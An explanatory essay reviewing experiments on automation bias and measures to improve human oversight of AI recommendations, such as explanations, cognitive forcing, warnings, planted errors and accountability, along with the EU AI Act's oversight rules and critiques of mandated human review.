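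Explanations also did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure using written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI models were systematically biased, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, so clinicians should have been able to see when a diagnosis had a poor basis.

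| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

Clinicians did slightly better with explanations in both cases, as we would expect if explanations helped them tell good advice from bad. But the improvement with the biased model was not statistically significant, and most of the harm remained.

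Explanations seem to work better when they make the AI's answer easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with a simulated AI system. In a hard maze, an explanation reduced over-reliance when it made a wrong route easy to see, but not when it took as much effort to check as the maze itself.

Sources can also make checking easier. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while sources made people more likely to accept correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones. A source gives people something to compare the output with. If a system recommends refusing a benefits claim, a link to the claimant's bank statement would probably help the benefits officer more than a paragraph about the claimant's finances.

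A recent trial with doctors seems more favourable to explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw a language model's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw its standard output, and 12.2 points more often than those without any AI.

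However, the model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 16 of the 20 cases compared with 15 for its standard output. If the radiologists had followed all the advice, that one extra case would account for 5 of the 7.2 points. A cleaner test would present the same diagnoses in both formats.

A list of five possible diagnoses with reasons was slightly longer than the step-by-step version but did not significantly improve on working without AI, so length alone does not explain why the step-by-step version did well.

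### When an explanation justifies less monitoring

People also hope that explanations will make users trust AI systems more. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) argues that explanations do this only if they justify a belief that the system is trustworthy, and if this belief causes the user to monitor the system less.

An officer who stops opening files because the explanations look professional meets only the second condition, because she monitors less but her belief is unjustified. If another officer learns from the explanations that the software applies the rules correctly, yet opens just as many files as before, she meets only the first.

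Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can meet both conditions for the system's user. A doctor can learn how reliable an AI system is without explanations, by comparing its diagnoses with her own over many cases. Reading an explanation of every diagnosis is also a way of monitoring the system, so a doctor who depends on explanations is still monitoring it.

They think explanations could still justify public trust. A patient relies on a doctor who uses the AI system, not on the system alone. If explanations help the doctor catch the system's errors, the patient has less reason to worry about the two together. The patient can then trust the system only because the doctor does not trust it completely, which seems paradoxical.

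The argument is persuasive if explanations help doctors catch errors. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians were less accurate with the biased model than alone, even when they had explanations. Her doctor's access to those explanations would therefore not have been a good reason for a patient to relax.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they can accept an output. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a doctor who is about to settle on the obvious diagnosis.

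Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI system suggested replacements, but a quarter of the time it failed to recognise the right ingredient.

In the first forcing design, participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the second, they chose an answer themselves and could change it after seeing the suggestion. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message claimed that the system was processing the image. Other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and some worked without AI. The table gives results for the first step, finding the ingredient.

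| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI system was wrong, but people still did much better on those questions without AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

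Forcing did not improve accuracy overall, which suggests that it made people less accurate when the system was right. If a quarter of the system's suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that people given a correct suggestion found the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time when they saw it immediately and 67 per cent of the time with forcing. People became more suspicious with forcing, but also somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, as their sensitivity, in signal detection terms, rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5.

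On these figures, forcing gains 19 points when the AI system is wrong and loses 5 when it is right, so it produces more right answers only if more than about a fifth of the suggestions are wrong. This estimate is rough, because the difference in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance. But a measure that helps with a system that errs a quarter of the time could easily do harm with one that errs 2 per cent of the time, unless missed errors are much more serious than mistaken rejections.

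Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait before each of the benefits officer's 200 decisions would add 100 minutes a day. If the wait applied only to the 20 decisions with a warning, it would add 10 minutes.

People seem to dislike the interfaces that best protect them from a system's mistakes. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. Comparing the designs directly gave weaker support. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate suggestions (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but did not trust or like them significantly less, or find the task harder.

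Buçinca and colleagues also compared the effect of forcing on people with a high and a low *need for cognition*, meaning how much they enjoy thinking hard. When the AI system was wrong, people with a high need for cognition improved from 2 to 11 per cent on the complete task. Those with a low need for cognition went from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not a significant change. Both groups improved by a similar amount on the easier step of finding the ingredient. Forcing may make almost anyone look again, but this helps less if they cannot or will not work through the rest of the problem.

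### Questions about an AI system's plan

Most research on over-reliance concerns decisions with right and wrong answers. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that people who use AI to write may need to work without interruption, which makes it more disruptive to force them to stop and check.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on writing tasks in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. The 214 participants reviewed an AI system's plan and the draft based on it for tasks such as analysing product reviews and summarising a news article. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step.

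Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. The group asked that question had the lowest rates of both accepting flawed work and rejecting sound work. But only the what-if group accepted significantly more flawed work than this group. The difference from the control group was not significant, so the results don't establish that the question was better than nothing.

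A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the first. It found that people who answered the question about assumptions had significantly lower odds of judging the work correctly than the control group. It also found that people were more accurate on flawed plans than on sound ones, although the simple averages show the opposite. Both contradictions would disappear if the analysis had actually predicted wrong judgements instead of right ones, and that would mean the question did help.

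Dropouts may also have affected the comparison. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in rotation, but 60 people finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. At least a quarter of the assumptions group must therefore have dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more patient or careful.

The questions did not make the work feel significantly more demanding. Users found the what-if question more helpful, but the people who answered it did worst. An office that chose between such questions by asking its officers which was more helpful might therefore pick the wrong one.

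### Reflection machines

A *reflection machine* poses questions to users about their own decisions. If a benefits officer signs a refusal, the questions might be which document persuaded her, or whether anything in the file supports the claim. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend such machines as a source of "epistemic friction", which they hope will lead operators to trust decision aids more critically.

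The proposal might help with strong automation bias, in which a person sees evidence against an output and follows the output anyway. A 30-second delay gives her time to look at the file, but she has already seen the payslips in it. Asking her why they did not change her mind might make her take them seriously.

A reflection machine's questions might also teach an officer to write better excuses. If she answers the same question 200 times a day, she will soon have a standard reply, and a refusal with a written justification could look better considered than it was. The what-if question is similar, so its poor results are a reason for caution. A good trial would show people evidence against an output, confirm that they had read it, and then ask some of them a question and give the others a pause of the same length.

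Jovchevski and colleagues also recommend *defeaters*, a term from philosophy for things that take away a person's justification for a belief. In the benefits office, a defeater could be a note that the software often misreads payslips from a particular employer. Such a note seems more likely than a general question to help the officer tell correct decisions from incorrect ones, because it gives a reason to doubt some decisions and not others. The office can only write it after someone has discovered the fault.

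### Warnings and displays of uncertainty

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways to present a language model's advice. The researchers asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Everyone answered alone first and then saw the advice, which was wrong about as often as it was right.

One group saw a reminder to verify the information. A second group saw red and pink highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. A third group saw an argument that did not state the answer it supported, so they had to work it out themselves. A control group saw the advice unchanged.

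All three measures reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but mostly by reducing reliance in general. On the logic questions, highlighting and leaving the answer unstated helped people keep their own answers when the advice was wrong, but people also seemed to follow correct advice less. Only the reminder led people to follow correct advice more and wrong advice less, and only on the logic questions.

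To measure improvement, Bo and colleagues divided the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. This ratio can rise even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. Someone who follows 80 per cent of right advice and 60 per cent of wrong advice has a ratio of 1.33. If she becomes more suspicious and follows 40 and 20 per cent, the ratio rises to 2, but her signal detection sensitivity stays at about 0.59. A general change in suspicion cannot explain the reminder's success, because the two rates moved in opposite directions.

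The result could still be due to chance, since the reminder was the only measure to improve the ratio significantly, in one of about a dozen comparisons. The reminder was also the same sentence every time, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) concludes that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, although the reminder changed behaviour more usefully than the other measures did.

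The highlighting may have failed because the colours showed how predictable each word was, while readers want to know whether the conclusion is true. A model can give "large" and "big" similar probabilities when either word would do, yet give a high probability to the words of a false conclusion.

The experiment probably understates how much these measures can help people who would otherwise accept advice at once. All participants, including the control group, had to answer before seeing the advice, which is one of the cognitive forcing measures that Buçinca and colleagues tested.

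A warning about a particular case looks more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the recommendations. Some of the doctors also saw two cues. One was general, ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other was an accuracy rating for each case, averaged from the results of three language models from different families and shown as a number and a traffic light. Doctors who saw both cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations.

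An average over right and wrong recommendations cannot show whether the doctors became better at telling them apart. The design should help them do this, because a red light marks a particular case. But the errors may have been unusually easy for other models to detect, because the researchers inserted them deliberately and there was no reason for other models to share them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar material may make it too, so the light could be green for a wrong recommendation.

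### Training that includes failures

People often treat a machine much the same after being told that it can fail. In the process plant experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, all 24 participants learned that the diagnostic aid might make mistakes, and half of them also experienced some of its failures during training. That half later checked significantly more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis than the other half did, though still not all of them.

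This is good evidence that experience of failures makes people check more. The readings showed whether a diagnosis was right, so extra checks could help people tell right diagnoses from wrong ones, not just make them more suspicious. But the experiment had 24 participants, too few to show how many wrong diagnoses the training would stop people from following.

Training of this kind takes little time compared with a delay before every decision, but its effect may fade as the machine keeps working. In the study of silent defects in AI-written code, people may have relaxed after a single success, so an office might need to repeat the training.

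General training in AI does not seem to be enough to make users check its recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors, all trained in AI. Diagnostic accuracy was 73.3 per cent among those who saw some wrong recommendations from a language model and 84.9 per cent among those who saw only correct ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Because the trial included no untrained doctors, we can't tell whether the training reduced the harm.

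### Planted errors

Planted errors keep testing people while they work, unlike training, which happens beforehand. Airports use a system called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds or fails to respond, the system reveals that the weapon was a test.

Planted errors are meant to counter people's tendency to miss things they rarely see. In an experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did.

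A further study by Wolfe's team in 2007 found that when targets were rare, people mainly became less willing to report one, not worse at telling whether one was there. Short periods with many targets and full feedback made people more willing again, and this lasted into later periods when targets were rare. The remedy mainly changed response bias, which can be the right change for airport screeners because missing a bomb is much worse than searching a harmless bag.

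Feedback may also help people tell right advice from wrong if it teaches them what errors look like. In the puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave, people who received rewards and feedback rejected wrong advice more often and right advice less often. A benefits officer who rarely hears about her mistakes could learn in the same way from errors planted in the system's advice.

Planting errors would also let the office estimate the probability *d* that an officer catches an error, which is otherwise hard to measure. Suppose the office plants 10 errors a day for 20 working days. If the officer catches 100 of the 200, the office can estimate her rate at 50 per cent, give or take about 7 percentage points. It could use that estimate to judge whether her checks are worth the time they take.

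The estimate applies only to errors like the planted ones. If the office plants absurd rents but the software's real errors are misread pensions, the officer may get very good at spotting absurd rents without getting better at catching misread pensions. The measure also takes time that she could spend on real claims. The office must withdraw each planted decision before it takes effect, because otherwise the test could cancel a family's rent payment, which would be worse than most of the errors it is meant to prevent.

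### Being answerable for the decision

Another way to make people check is to tell them they will have to justify their performance. Skitka and colleagues tried this in 2000 with a flight simulation like the one in their earlier experiments. People who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Having to answer for how quickly they responded or how well they kept the target centred did not have the same benefit.

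Holding people accountable for accuracy gave them a reason to look at the instruments, which were always right. It would not help a benefits officer whose file contains no evidence of the error, and it might make her more anxious.

Jovchevski and colleagues also found in the same study that people who believed computers make better decisions than humans were only slightly more likely to follow wrong instructions. In earlier work, where all the information was easy to see, this belief strongly predicted whether people followed them. So when checking takes effort, giving people a reason to check may matter more than persuading them that computers are fallible.

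Accountability worked less well with professionals. In the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, telling airline pilots that they would be held accountable made no significant difference, possibly because they already felt accountable. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not show that an airline could get pilots to check more or make fewer errors by making them feel accountable.

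Employers can also encourage unchecked acceptance through what they hold people accountable for. If the benefits office questions every officer who overrules the software but never one who follows it, a cautious officer will approve the software's recommendations, and she will do so faster if the office counts only decisions per day. To reward officers for telling right recommendations from wrong ones, the office would have to weigh wrong acceptances and wrong rejections by the harm each does, which requires finding out which decisions were wrong.

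### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to over-rely on a system's output.

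High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so the benefits office's software would be covered if the office were in the EU. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

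Awareness is a weak requirement, because a provider could put a reminder on every screen and argue that officers are aware of automation bias, even if they sign as many wrong decisions as before. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier have criticised the Act for concentrating on providers, because much of the bias depends on how an employer organises the work. The employer, not the provider of the benefits software, decides that an officer must sign 200 decisions a day. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no limit on their workload.

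Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In general, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate checks should work better than the joint monitoring in Skitka's experiment, but both people may still accept a false match that looks convincing.

### Whether required review does more harm than good

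The legal scholar Ben Green objects to the whole approach. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that requiring it anyway makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for them.

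The second fault could hurt claimants. Suppose officers working without software get 4 per cent of decisions wrong, and a supplier offers software that gets 8 per cent wrong. The office would never let the software run alone, but buys it because an officer will review every decision. Nobody has measured how many errors officers catch in review. If they catch three-quarters, 2 per cent of decisions will be wrong, and claimants will be better off. If they catch only a quarter, 6 per cent will be wrong, and claimants will be worse off than before.

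Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply to Green is that people sometimes oversee algorithms well. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied workers who screened calls to a child welfare hotline with the help of a risk score. For a time, a fault made the tool show some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Unlike many overseers, they also had information that the tool did not use, which they got from the call. Green's first claim therefore has exceptions, but an agency cannot tell from this case whether its own staff will be one of them.

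Sarah Sterz and colleagues suggested in 2024 that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, adequate access to information about the system and its situation, control over her own conduct, and the right intentions. Their proposal offers a way to act on Green's demand more than it rebuts him, since an agency could check for each condition before relying on an overseer. An officer with no time to open files, for example, lacks adequate access to information, even if her intentions are good.

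Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that human reviewers can do more than catch errors. A reviewer can also explain a decision to the person it affects, treat that person with dignity, or take responsibility for the decision. A claimant might reasonably want to speak to someone who can listen, even if that person is no better than the software at applying the rules.

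That is a good reason to keep people involved, but it does not justify counting them as a safeguard against error. Relying on them in this way can also be unfair to the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system they barely control goes wrong. An officer who signs 200 decisions a day and has no time to discover the errors in 4 of them is in this position, whether or not the law says she is in charge.
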